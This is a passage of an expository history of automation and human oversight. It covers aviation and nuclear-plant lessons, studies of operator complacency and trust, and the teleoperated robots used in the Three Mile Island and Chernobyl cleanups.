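To preserve operators' skills, she suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and said they should pay for simulators instead. Simulator training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual corrections, and she supported wiring the main instruments directly so that they would keep working if the computer failed.

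She admitted that several of these remedies have drawbacks. A computer that makes decisions slowly enough for a person to follow may control the plant less efficiently. Creating artificial failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the machine. The systems that need human help least often may need the most spending on training. Almost thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technological fields to see where the ironies she had described persisted.

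### Pilots and their warnings

Accident reports had raised many of the same worries in aviation. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that engineers could now automate almost any cockpit task and needed to ask whether they should. Wiener and Curry suspected that cockpits might already be automated beyond the best level.

It is useful to distinguish automating control from automating monitoring. An autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilot monitors it, whereas a warning system monitors the flight while the pilot flies. A designer can automate either one heavily without the other, and the two go wrong in different ways.

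A crash near Miami in December 1972 illustrates the first kind. The crew of an Eastern Airlines jet put it on autopilot at 2,000 feet while they all investigated a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descent. An altitude chime sounded, but nobody noticed, and they flew into the ground on a clear night. Wiener and Curry complained that autopilots fail so "gracefully" that the crew may not notice until the aircraft is far off course. Bainbridge later made the same complaint about process controllers.

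In 1979 a device meant to keep pilots from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry contributed to that same mistake. The device was fitted to the Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft. If it detected a loss of power during take-off, it turned the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On a flight from Los Angeles, a broken hose made the device act on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

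Pilots can act on a false warning or disregard a valid one. In Denver in 1976, a crew braked at about 150 knots during take-off because of a false stall warning, and the aircraft ran off the runway. Two years later a captain continued his approach despite three ground-proximity warnings, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and overran the far end. The number of warnings had also grown, from 188 warning and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the larger 747.

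Wiener and Curry knew of no accident report that cited a loss of flying skill, but instructors had noticed such losses. One airline doubled its en-route training for co-pilots moving from a highly automated jet to command of an older one, because good pilots had become passive after only eight or nine months. Many pilots had begun switching the autopilot off regularly to stay in practice, a remedy that Bainbridge expected plant managers to laugh at.

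Lists of accidents exaggerate the danger of automation, because the accidents it prevents are rarely reported. Crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically since Congress made ground-proximity warnings compulsory in 1974, and Wiener and Curry on balance strongly favoured the device, despite its false alarms. *Human factors of the high technology cockpit*, a later piece of NASA research, found that the new equipment was very reliable and reduced physical work, but demanded more planning and monitoring and created opportunities for more serious errors. After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Airlines Flight 007 in 1983, which many people blamed on automation, Wiener argued that pilots should return to a more active role, with computers supporting their decisions.

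### Experiments on watching and skill

The half-hour limit in Bainbridge's argument comes from Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed targets. He had people watch a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second and report whenever it jumped two steps. The pointer made 12 double jumps in each half hour of a two-hour session. People missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which performance changed little. Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for this result, since people still caught nearly three-quarters of the double jumps after the first half hour. But serious plant failures are far rarer than the double jumps, which came every few minutes, so the experiment may understate the problem she described.

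Whether automatic help improves performance depends on the workload. Bainbridge describes two studies by Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, computer advice made the whole system perform worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

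The clearest experiment on overreliance came a decade later, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any engine fault that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those with the changeable one. When watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very well with either system. The lapse therefore seems to come from sensible people giving their attention to work that appears to need it more, which makes it hard to cure by telling operators to be careful.

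Evidence on skill loss is harder to collect, because it takes months of real work. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible polyps on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

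Bainbridge would have predicted this drop, and it occurred among experienced doctors. But the researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use the AI, so something else may have changed between them. The centres were also busier in the second period, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. The study is therefore stronger evidence that skill can decline within months than it is of the size of the decline.

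### How much to trust a machine

In *Trust Between Humans and Machines, and the Design of Decision Aids* (1987), Bonnie Muir argued that designers should aim to make operators' trust in an automatic aid match its reliability, because people decide whether to use an aid according to how much they trust it. An operator who trusts a poor machine will miss its errors, and one who distrusts a good machine will override it or do the work herself. The Three Mile Island crew made both mistakes within minutes, trusting the valve's light too much and the injection system too little.

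Muir borrowed psychologists' account of trust between people, in which a person first trusts a partner because the partner's behaviour is predictable, later because the partner has proved dependable, and finally on faith about situations that have not yet come up. She therefore wanted users to see how a machine behaves across many situations, including those it handles badly. In experiments she ran with Neville Moray, published in 1996, people operated a simulated pasteurising plant. The more they trusted its automatic controls, the more they used them and the less they watched them.

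However, experience is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one shift in 1,000. An alarm detects it 99% of the time and goes off falsely in 1% of normal shifts. Out of 100,000 shifts, about 99 will have a true alarm and 999 a false one, so only 9% of alarms are real. An operator who learns to doubt this alarm is well calibrated in Muir's sense but will still ignore a real one. Better displays can solve this only if they let her check each alarm quickly. At Three Mile Island, a reading of the valve's actual position would have made such a check possible.

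### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better displays or training could solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with Three Mile Island, he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people design and run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for recovery.

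Perrow argued that either property alone is manageable. A university is complex, but its mistakes unfold slowly enough for people to correct them. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can predict how it will fail. In a system with both properties, several small faults can combine before anyone understands what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he expected them to be rare. Adding safety devices helps less than it appears to, because each device creates new interactions. The stuck relief valve and the propeller mechanism on the Nord 262 were both safety devices.

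Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage such a plant. Tight coupling requires strict central rules, because there is no time for discussion, but the plant's complexity means that people on the spot must be able to depart from those rules. He thought no organisation could do both well, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

The Davis-Besse incident is a serious problem for this view. The same sequence had already occurred, an engineer had described what it could do at full power, and a page of instructions might have prevented the accident. Andrew Hopkins made this objection in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), which attributes the accident to ordinary management failures. A defender of Perrow could reply that the warning stands out from the industry's many other memoranda only in hindsight. But Perrow offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is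 hard to say what evidence would count against him. His point about safety devices is more secure, because designers can check what each new device will do when it acts at the wrong time.

### How long a plant must manage alone

Many nuclear engineers instead concluded from the same facts that a plant should not depend on people at all in the first minutes of an accident, since the automatic injection had been right and the operators had been wrong.

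The industry had been trying to make this a rule since before the accident. The American Nuclear Society's draft standard, *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, dates from 1976, and in 1978 the NRC listed the matter among its unresolved safety issues. The NRC's *Item B-17* explains that existing plants relied on operators to respond to some disturbances, and that the agency had to decide how much time operators needed and whether to require automatic action instead. At some reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling by hand after a leak so that it drew on water already spilled in the building, and a larger break left them less time to do it.

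The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests for operator actions. A designer could take credit for an action in the safety analysis only if it passed. Otherwise the plant needed an automatic system or a different design.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a leak triggers an alarm after 2 minutes and the rule allows the crew 10 minutes to work out what is wrong. The crew then needs 3 minutes to operate the controls, and the plant takes 4 minutes to respond, for a total of 19 minutes. The designer can leave the action to the crew if the leak would damage the core after 25 minutes, but must automate it if the damage would come after 15, even though a quick crew might act in time. West German practice was simpler and stricter, and generally required plants to cope without any operator action for the first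 30 minutes.

Setting the waiting times required evidence, but little research had been published on how operators respond to severe accidents. *Safety-related operator actions* describes a model, produced by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1984, that predicts how long crews will take to complete an action correctly. Its predictions are probability distributions, so a designer can allow for slow crews as well as average ones.

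Bainbridge agreed with the engineers that automatic systems should handle failures that take seconds. Her objection applies afterwards, when the crew must take over a plant that those systems have been controlling through an emergency for ten or thirty minutes. By then the crew may have had time to think, which is the purpose of the rule, but they still need practice and instruments that show the true state of the plant.

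The time rules stopped designers from relying on fast human action but still let operators act quickly. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut the injection within about five minutes, a period in which a safety analysis of this kind would have assumed they did nothing. An interlock, a device that blocks an action until stated safety conditions hold, could have kept the injection running. On the Nord 262, however, an interlock would have been the wrong choice, because the automatic device was at fault and the crew needed to be able to overrule it. Locking people out is safer only where designers have good evidence that the machine acts correctly more often than a hurried person and that its mistakes do less harm.

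American plants still work with time limits for human action. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024) covers how to calculate, validate and then keep track of the time available for each time-limited action.

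## Remote-controlled robots in the Three Mile Island basement

Cooling water that escaped during the 1979 accident collected in the basement of the reactor building, carrying radioactive caesium and strontium from the damaged fuel. More water leaked in over the next two years, some of it river water from the building's air coolers. By September 1981, when the cleanup team began to treat it, the basement held about 2.4 million litres of water, nearly 2.6 metres deep. Removing the water left sludge on the floor and a band of contamination around the walls, which the engineers called the "bathtub ring".

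Workers had gone back into the upper part of the building in July 1980, but the basement stayed closed to them. *Robotics development at TMI-2* (1986), a paper from GPU Nuclear, the company that ran the plant, puts the radiation there at 10 to 1,000 roentgens an hour. For gamma rays a roentgen is roughly a rem, so a worker would have reached the quarterly limit of 3 rem in 18 minutes at the lowest level and in about 11 seconds at the highest. Half an hour at the highest level would have given a dose of about 500 rem, which kills roughly half of people who are not treated.

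### From a handshake to the first entry

The cleanup team had looked for a machine to buy, but no teleoperator on the market in 1980 met its requirements, according to *Operations and achievements of remote equipment at TMI-2* (1988). The team tried what it could find, including machines by Jan Hodges, a Michigan man who had built mobile devices for animated films. One of Hodges's machines flushed out spilled resin in the building next door. *Teleoperators and remote devices for nuclear applications* (1985) lists seven teleoperators that GPU Nuclear had evaluated at the site, including Herman, Fred, Louie and Moose, and counts four of the seven as successful in recovery work.

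William "Red" Whittaker was a young professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, a few hours' drive away. The university had founded its Robotics Institute in 1979, the year of the accident, with money from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. The project began with a visit in early 1983 by GPU and its main cleanup contractor, Bechtel, according to *Red Whittaker and the robots that helped clean up TMI-2* (Michal, 2009). The two sides shook hands on an agreement in June and signed a contract in September. The Electric Power Research Institute, whose managers had been cautious about autonomous machines, paid for the development.

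Most of the builders were undergraduates. John Bares, then in his second year, recalled that the group had "a dream and a few pieces of paper" when it persuaded the cleanup officials (The Allegheny Front, *Robots helped clean up Three Mile Island. That was just the beginning*, 2019). The team grew to about 20 people and built the first vehicle in around six months. It arrived at the plant in a rental truck in April 1984.

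The vehicle did not go into the basement until November. GPU and Bechtel spent the preceding seven months training the drivers, testing the vehicle, assessing the effects on health and planning the operation. This preparation took slightly longer than the construction, understandably, since nobody knew much about the basement. Nobody had put a camera down there. The reactor had started commercial operation only three months before the accident, and Whittaker recalled that the engineers did not even know whether the builders had finished hanging the doors. They also had to guess how deep the mud was and whether the vehicle would fit through the narrowest places.

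### A vehicle that people could wash

The builders called their machine the Remote Reconnaissance Vehicle, or RRV, and plant engineers often called it the Rover. It had six wheels, two half-horsepower electric motors, lights and television cameras. It weighed about 250 kilograms, although GPU Nuclear's figures in kilograms and pounds do not quite match.

The team chose wheels over tracks, although tracks would have been an obvious choice for mud and rubble. Tracks were more intricate, could fail in more ways and were hard to clean. Radioactive sludge can lodge in a track's many joints and gaps, whereas a worker can hose down most of a wheel.

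The RRV had to be easy to clean because workers in protective suits still had to approach it whenever it needed a repair or a different tool, and any dirt on it would expose them to radiation. Carnegie Mellon therefore sealed the vehicle so that it could go under water and withstand high-pressure washing, and chose materials that would survive the washing.

A thin, ribbon-like cable supplied power, carried the driver's commands to the vehicle and brought back the television pictures. The cable was wound around a reel on the vehicle, which could lay it on the floor as it moved instead of dragging an ever longer length around corners from a fixed reel. A battery-powered, radio-controlled machine could have run down or lost its signal behind concrete. The cable avoided both problems, but the operators had to worry about several hundred feet of it getting caught.

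Bechtel's engineers later added a radiation detector simply by mounting it with its indicator in view of the television cameras, so the driver could read the radiation level off the screen. *Development of a remote reconnaissance vehicle for hazardous area service* (1985) describes further changes that GPU Nuclear made so that the university's machine would work reliably in a contaminated area.

The team built two RRVs and planned from the start to send only one into the basement. The other stayed uncontaminated, and technicians used it for training and for developing new tools and techniques. It could also supply spare parts. Technicians could fix a mistake on this vehicle by hand and lose only some time, but the same mistake in the basement might have meant losing the other vehicle.

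### How the technicians drove it

For each job, the crew lowered the RRV through a hatch in the floor above. Technicians drove it using television monitors in a control room outside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. They steered it through mud, water and debris and recorded the first pictures of the basement since the accident.

The RRV had almost no autonomy. A technician chose where it went, what it looked at and when it came back, and steered it the whole way. *Conception, design, and development of the RRV and the RWV* (1988) accurately calls it a teleoperated system. The RRV barely fits on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because every level gives a computer some part in the job.

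More autonomy would have helped the cleanup team little, since the driver was already outside the building and the cable caused no noticeable delay. A computer would also have needed a map to plan a route, and the main purpose of the first trips was to find out what was there. Some automation made more sense once the team had the pictures and moved on to repeated jobs such as drilling. The drilling equipment the team added in 1985 was partly automated.

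People still steer most of the machines that enter damaged reactors. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. In April 2025, operators there used a remote-controlled telescopic device to reach into the second reactor's containment and pick up about a fifth of a gram of melted fuel as a sample. Tokyo Electric Power, the plant's owner, was preparing a larger remote-controlled robotic arm for the same work.

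### When nobody can fetch the robot

Stopping the RRV carried a risk, even though a stop button usually makes a machine safer. Its driver could stop it at any time, and a stationary vehicle in an empty basement could not hurt anyone. But if it would not start again, nobody could go in to retrieve it, and it might block the way for the next machine.

FenPac, a small engineering firm in New Jersey, therefore looked for faults that could leave the vehicle stranded. *Reliability analysis of the RRV-1 robot* (1985) presents this work, which the US Department of Energy's catalogue lists under two standard methods, failure mode analysis and fault tree analysis. In a failure mode analysis, engineers take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. To build a fault tree, they start from the event they want to avoid, here a robot that cannot come back, and trace the combinations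 of faults that could cause it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vehicle can return on either of two motors, each motor has a 2% chance of failing on a trip, and the cable has a 1% chance of jamming. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both motors is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. A jammed cable is therefore 25 times as likely to strand the vehicle, even though the cable is less likely to fail than either motor alone, so the engineers should concentrate on the cable.

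The analysis also separates faults that ruin a trip from faults that lose the robot, a difference that a count of breakdowns would not show. If the radiation detector fails, the crew has to repeat the survey, but the driver can still bring the robot back. If all the cameras fail, the driver may have to steer it blind past equipment that could catch the cable.

FenPac's results led to a programme of improvements, and the RRV worked in the basement for about four years. It is unclear how much the analysis contributed to the RRV's survival, because this was only one vehicle and GPU Nuclear was also making its own changes. Still, the hazard analysis covered a remote machine in actual use, and it dealt with a danger that a test in a clean laboratory could easily have missed, because there anyone can walk over and pick the robot up.

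### Drilling into the walls

By the middle of 1985 the RRV had surveyed the basement and brought back sludge, and GPU Nuclear wanted it to do heavier work. Engineers added tools for scouring surfaces, scooping up samples and vacuuming sediment. They also needed to know how far the radioactive material had soaked into the concrete walls. If it lay near the surface, they could use a machine to strip off a thin layer, but if it had gone right through, they would have to clean the wall another way or take it down.

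For this job, Carnegie Mellon built the Core Sampler, a column of automated drills that cut small cylinders out of a wall at several heights. Michal lists it as a separate robot, but Scientific American's *Radioactive Robot* (2009) reports that the engineers attached it to the original Rover because that vehicle was already contaminated. David Giefer, the Bechtel engineer responsible for devices used in the cleanup, explained that "we didn't need more contaminated equipment".

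The robot drilled two of the cores on 26 November 1985 and a third in March 1986. Akers and Roybal examined these three cores, each 2.5 centimetres across, at a government laboratory in Idaho and described the work in *Examination of Concrete Samples from the TMI-2 Reactor Building Basement* (1987). They moved each core in steps of 0.16 centimetres past a narrow slit in a lead shield, so that the detector measured one thin slice at a time.

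| Concrete | Length of core | Time under water | Where the caesium was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted wall | 1.3 cm | About 9 months | Mostly in the first 0.3 to 0.5 cm |
| Painted wall | 2.2 cm | About 30 months | Almost all in the first 0.5 cm |
| Unpainted blocks around the lift | 3.2 cm | About 9 months | Spread much more evenly through the core |

The painted wall had stood in the water more than three times as long as the others, yet the caesium had hardly penetrated it. Its concrete was also denser, so the paint may be only part of the reason. The blocks were porous, and water had got into the hollow space inside them and soaked in from both faces, so stripping the surface would do little to clean them.

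Akers and Roybal then left the cores in clean water mixed with the same chemicals as the reactor coolant. Over four months, up to 78% of the caesium and up to 93% of the strontium came out. This suggested that soaking the wall could draw out the radioactive material, which would be much gentler than breaking the wall up. Three small cores are a weak basis for predicting how a whole basement will behave, but *TMI-2 reactor building basement concrete activity distribution* (1988) later also concluded that soaking could remove the material.

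### The Workhorse

The third machine, formally named the Remote Work Vehicle but called the Workhorse by most people, was meant for heavy cleaning and demolition. It was a large four-wheeled stainless steel machine with a claw on an extending boom that could reach high up the walls. It could wash surfaces, drill large cores, lift things and cut up concrete, and Whittaker has a photograph of it taking apart a concrete staircase. Like the RRV, it was teleoperated, so its complexity was in its mechanics rather than in decision-making.

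The designers prepared the Workhorse for the basement by installing important parts in pairs, so that it could continue if one failed. They also kept the pressure inside the machine higher than outside, so that a leak would blow outwards and keep contamination out. The Workhorse arrived at the plant in 1986, but the cleanup team never sent it into the basement. Whittaker eventually bought it back for a dollar.

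Champeny and Whittaker (1989), in *Conception and Development of Two Mobile Teleoperated Systems for Three Mile Island*, judged that the Workhorse had overcome the limitations of earlier machines and could do the decontamination and demolition it was built for. Michal, whose article draws heavily on Whittaker, attributes its idleness to better tools for the RRV and the Core Sampler, which made the larger machine unnecessary.

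Bares is more critical of the Workhorse. He told Scientific American that the cleanup team had asked for a Swiss army knife and the students built one "on steroids". Ten years later he told The Allegheny Front that the robot was complicated and "not highly reliable", and that he was sometimes rather glad nobody had used it for real.

Giefer, who would have had to work with the machine, said it had "too many complexities" and would have been a nightmare to clean and repair. He had praised the simple Rover, so he was not against robots in general.

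These explanations are compatible. The RRV could take over some of the work because its tools were simple enough to bolt on and change one at a time. Giefer's objection explains why the engineers would prefer that arrangement even if the Workhorse could do more. Bares's testimony is especially credible because he was criticising something he had helped to build, although he and Giefer were both speaking more than 20 years later. The Workhorse never worked in the basement, so any claim about how much repair it would have needed there is a prediction.

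There may also have been less need for the demolition robot, regardless of how complicated it was. By 1990 people and machines had done most of the cleanup, and the plant's managers and federal safety officials decided to let the remaining contamination decay. They judged that removing it would be more expensive and worse for workers' health. A demolition robot is much less useful if the walls can be left standing. Water could also draw much of the contamination out of concrete, which made demolition less necessary.

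Even so, Giefer's complaint points to a real safety drawback, which the Workhorse's paired parts illustrate well. Suppose a machine has ten essential parts, each with a 2% chance of failing during a job, and failures are independent. With single parts, the chance that a failure stops the machine is about 18%. If the designers fit two of each part, the machine stops only when both parts of a pair fail, and the chance of that is about 0.4%. However, the machine now has 20 parts that can break, so the chance that at least one needs repair rises to about 33%.

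| | Machine stops in the basement | Something needs repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten single parts | 18% | 18% |
| Ten pairs | 0.4% | 33% |

The pairs are clearly worth having on a robot that nobody can fetch. But a worker in a suit has to do the extra repairs, close to a machine that has been in radioactive mud, and a machine with more parts usually takes longer to wash and open up. Making the robot more dependable can therefore increase the radiation dose to the people who maintain it. The pairs may also help less than the table suggests, because radiation or a leak can damage both parts at once.

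The Carnegie Mellon team had accepted this reasoning when it rejected tracks for the RRV. That decision is better evidence than the later recollections, because the team made it before the first machine had been used, and for the same reasons Giefer later gave for leaving the Workhorse outside. Simplicity alone did not make a remote machine succeed, as crews found when they sent remote-controlled vehicles onto the Chernobyl roof in 1986. But at Three Mile Island the work was not urgent, and the driver could take months to learn the job and practise on an uncontaminated duplicate of the simple vehicle.

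## Robots and soldiers on the Chernobyl roof

The Three Mile Island crews could take months to prepare for a single trip, but the Soviet Union had much less time after an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The blast threw pieces of fuel and graphite, the material that slows neutrons in this type of reactor, onto the surrounding roofs. The government planned to have the neighbouring third reactor, which shared a ventilation unit with the fourth, running again by the end of 1987. Workers first had to clear the third reactor's roof, and they meant to push the debris back into the hole where the fourth reactor had been.

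Some pieces were small, while others took several men to move. The roofing felt had also become radioactive, so it had to come off.

### How strong the radiation was

Published dose rates differ widely. ChernobylX's *Chernobyl Robots* (2021), a tour company's history, puts the radiation on the roof at up to 3,000 roentgens an hour, with 10,000 in some places, and Gizmodo gives the same figures. St. Petersburg Polytechnic University's *О вкладе политехников в ликвидацию последствий аварии на Чернобыльской АЭС* (2016), an anniversary article, reports that robots worked in fields of up to 20,000 roentgens an hour. That figure covers the whole station, including a pool under the destroyed reactor where the level reached 15,000. The official in charge of decontamination later gave a figure of 1,000 rads an hour from the ruin.

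Much of this spread probably comes from differences in where people measured. Radiation from a small object falls with the square of the distance, so a fragment that gives 10,000 roentgens an hour at 10 centimetres gives 100 at a metre. A single figure for a roof covered in fragments therefore means little.

The army set a limit of 20 rem for each man on the roof. A roentgen is roughly equal to a rem, so a man would reach the limit in 72 seconds at 1,000 roentgens an hour, 24 seconds at 3,000 and about 7 seconds at 10,000.

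### The machines

People drove all the main roof machines from a distance. *Needs Assessment for Remote Systems Technology at the Chornobyl Unit 4 Shelter* (Carteret, Hamel and colleagues, 1997) describes the early remote work at the destroyed reactor as manual control or teleoperation. The machines differed mainly in how they received power and commands, and in how well they could cross rubble.

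The best-known machine, STR-1, came from VNIItransmash, a Soviet institute that drew on its experience with Lunokhod 1, the rover that reached the Moon in 1970. *STR-1 Specialized transport robot*, which relies on a 1993 book by specialists in planetary rovers, reports that the institute designed and built it in less than two months. It weighed about a tonne, carried a bulldozer blade 2 metres wide and moved at 0.46 kilometres an hour. The driver controlled it by radio, using pictures from cameras on the vehicle and a fixed camera on a mast. Two silver-zinc batteries powered it, so it had no cable to catch on the debris. It could connect itself to a charger without anyone going near it.

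The designers put the vehicle's electronic circuits in a lead-shielded container. They built the chassis control circuits from relays, magnet-operated switches that contain no semiconductors for radiation to damage. They painted the vehicle white so that the driver could see it against the dark roof.

STR-1 worked on the roofs of the third reactor and the ventilation unit between 8 August and 10 October 1986. ChernobylX repeats a claim that it spared almost 1,000 soldiers. But according to the designers' 1993 account, STR-1 and the other robots did not play a decisive role in cleaning the roofs. This is credible because the designers had reason to praise their own machine.

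The reason STR-1 stopped is less clear. Chernobyl Story's *Autobots Assemble*, from another tour company, attributes the robot's troubles to radiation in its electronics, but it also wrongly describes the wheeled vehicle as running on treads. The same article describes difficulty getting the robots onto the roof. Cranes lifted them there until one crane broke down, and helicopters then took over. In October a helicopter caught a crane's ropes and crashed, and the authorities banned flights over the station. STR-1's work on the roof ended the same month, so the ban may have contributed.

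Bauman Moscow State Technical University built the **Mobot**, a 430-kilogram tracked vehicle, for the chemical troops. A driver controlled it through a 200-metre cable, which also supplied its power. It had a bulldozer bucket and a grab on an arm, and it did a wider range of jobs than STR-1. It cleared debris, removed highly radioactive pieces, cut empty pipes with explosive cord and laid sandbags as a mould for fresh concrete. Chernobyl Story claims that radiation made the Mobot's electronics fail too, but it attributes the machine to West Germany, so its account is weak evidence.

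The Central Research Institute of Robotics and Technical Cybernetics, in Leningrad, already had two generations of general-purpose robots when the reactor exploded. Its director, Yevgeny Yurevich, judged them completely unsuitable for intense radiation. In two months, his staff built about 15 simple machines, each for a particular job, from modules they had already tested. Small scouting robots carried cameras and radiation detectors, and one surveyed the pool under the reactor. Heavy machines pushed debris, and at least one of them carried its own power supply and was controlled by radio.

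Yurevich drove each new robot himself for its first few days while its future operators watched. When a new team arrived, the old operators worked beside them for a day or two to pass on what they had learned. According to an article from St. Petersburg Polytechnic University, the robots had surveyed more than 15,000 square metres and cleared 4,000 square metres of roof by April 1987. Yurevich's institute grew out of that university, and the article lists successes rather than breakdowns, so its claim that the heavy robots replaced several thousand soldiers should be treated with some caution.

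The MF-2 and MF-3 were tracked vehicles from West Germany, where a research laboratory at Jülich had developed them for nuclear work. The MF-2, nicknamed "Joker", dated from 1974. KHG's *Kabelgesteuertes Manipulatorfahrzeug MF3*, a data sheet from the German nuclear industry's emergency service, describes the MF-3 as able to climb stairs on four pivoting tracks. A 100-metre cable carried its mains power, commands and pictures. On the roof, both vehicles failed early and cleared little. The MF-3's cable kept getting tangled in rubble, and it was so short that the operator had to stand in a strong radiation field. Two men also risked their lives moving graphite out of the MF-2's way.

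### Did radiation destroy the electronics?

The usual explanation for the robots' failures is that radiation destroyed their electronics. This is plausible because gamma rays leave electric charge trapped in the insulating layers of a transistor, and as the charge builds up, the transistor stops switching when it should. A circuit that fails after a total dose of 10,000 rads would last ten hours at 1,000 rads an hour, but only one hour at 10,000. Thick lead shielding can make the circuit last considerably longer, but it adds weight to the vehicle.

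Gizmodo quotes Valery Legasov, a senior Soviet scientist at the accident, as saying in 1987 that where radiation was very high "the robot ceased to be a robot". Yurevich also attributed the German failures to radiation. ChernobylX adds that the MF-2's control circuits were on its underside, close to graphite that had melted into the roof.

The CIA's *Soviet Use of Imported and Domestic Robots for Chernobyl' Cleanup Operations* (1987) gives a different reason for the German failures. It says that West Germany's nuclear emergency service had supplied an MF-2, an MF-3 and a 30-ton remote-controlled machine, and that fluctuations in the power supply burned out their electronics shortly after they started work. This is plausible because, according to its data sheet, the MF-3 drew mains power through its cable, and the supply at a damaged power station was likely to be unsteady.

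The agency marked the report "not fully evaluated", with good reason. It repeats a rumour that the army had executed up to ten soldiers for trying to run away, and a claim of 100 million rads an hour at certain spots just after the accident, thousands of times higher than the other published figures. The CIA has blacked out the report's sources, but much of the detail concerns Blocher, the company that made the MF-3, which had reason to blame the customer's electricity rather than its own robot. Yurevich had an interest too, since Soviet institutes were competing for money to develop robots and a failure of foreign electronics made his own look better.

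Both explanations could be partly true. Radiation can damage the components that keep a voltage steady, and an engineer who found a burnt-out board might then blame the power supply. Only examining the circuits could settle the question, but the MF-2, which sits in a vehicle graveyard near the station, is still dangerously radioactive.

Craig Mazin, co-creator of HBO's *Chernobyl*, gave another explanation for the robot's failure. He said that Soviet officials refused to tell the West Germans how much radiation was on the roof, so the robot they sent could not withstand it. ChernobylX calls a version of this story a myth, because the MF-2 was already more than ten years old and nobody had built it to a false Soviet specification. This is a poor rebuttal, because Soviet officials could still have misled the Germans into choosing an unsuitable robot from those that already existed.

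Electronics were only part of the problem. In recordings he left, Legasov said that robots with reliable electronics got stuck on the wreckage, while robots that could cross it lost their electronics to gamma radiation. Carteret and colleagues found that complex remote systems often failed within days because of radiation damage, entanglement in debris and a general lack of robustness. Soviet officials also blamed moisture. The CIA report alleges that workers sabotaged equipment so they would not have to go back to the site, though nothing else supports this.

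STR-1 is the best evidence that radiation was not the robots' only problem. It had lead shielding and relays, and was in use on the same roofs over about nine weeks. Engineers could evidently build a machine that survived there for some time if they knew the conditions. They had more trouble building one that could also get through the rubble and do the work as well as a man with a shovel.

### The men called "bio-robots"

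On 18 September 1986 a commission from the Ministry of Defence arrived to decide whether soldiers should clear the third reactor's roof. According to Chernobyl History's *Cleaning of the 3-rd Chernobyl power unit*, the ministry's commission was at first categorically against it. The government commission running the cleanup overruled it, arguing that neither remote-controlled machines nor civilians could do the job.

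Scouts with radiation meters went up first and worked out 660 routes. The soldiers, whom officials called "bio-robots", then went up for no more than three minutes each, under a dose limit of 20 rem. They wore home-made protection cut from sheets of lead, but a sheet thin enough to wear stops only part of the gamma radiation.

Chernobyl History reports 1,021 men on the roof in September and another 1,500 in December. It gives an average dose of 10 rem for the September work, twice what American rules allowed a nuclear worker in a year. History vs. Hollywood's *Footage of Chernobyl Biorobots Cleaning the Roof* gives the often-repeated total of 3,828, which may include other roofs or months. ChernobylX gives roughly 3,000.

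The time limits vary as well. Each implies a different dose rate, if the men were to stay within 20 rem:

| Longest stay | Source | Highest average dose rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Gizmodo | 1,800 rem an hour |
| 90 seconds | ChernobylX | 800 rem an hour |
| 2 minutes | History vs. Hollywood | 600 rem an hour |
| 3 minutes | Chernobyl History | 400 rem an hour |

These time limits can all be correct if commanders set different ones for different parts of the roof. None would have been safe where radiation reached 3,000 roentgens an hour or more. Unless the soldiers avoided the worst spots or passed them quickly, some received higher doses than the records show.

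The recorded doses may well be too low. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) includes an estimate that cleanup workers near the station received an average of 170 millisieverts (17 rem) in 1986, more than the reported average for the roof. Both averages could be right, because a man on the roof might work for three minutes and go home while others stayed in weaker radiation for weeks. But people could also falsify readings. Yurevich twice swapped his dosimeter so that he could stay at the station when his recorded dose meant he should have gone home.

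Robots and soldiers worked on the roofs during the same period, though films and tour guides tend to say that the robots failed and soldiers replaced them. STR-1 was still working there when soldiers went up in September, and the Leningrad robots continued into the following spring. According to St. Petersburg Polytechnic University, soldiers cleared the higher levels with shovels, axes and crowbars and threw the debris onto a lower roof, where robot bulldozers pushed it into the hole. The robots could do the part of the job that involved pushing loose material across a fairly open surface.

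### Planning for a machine that may not work

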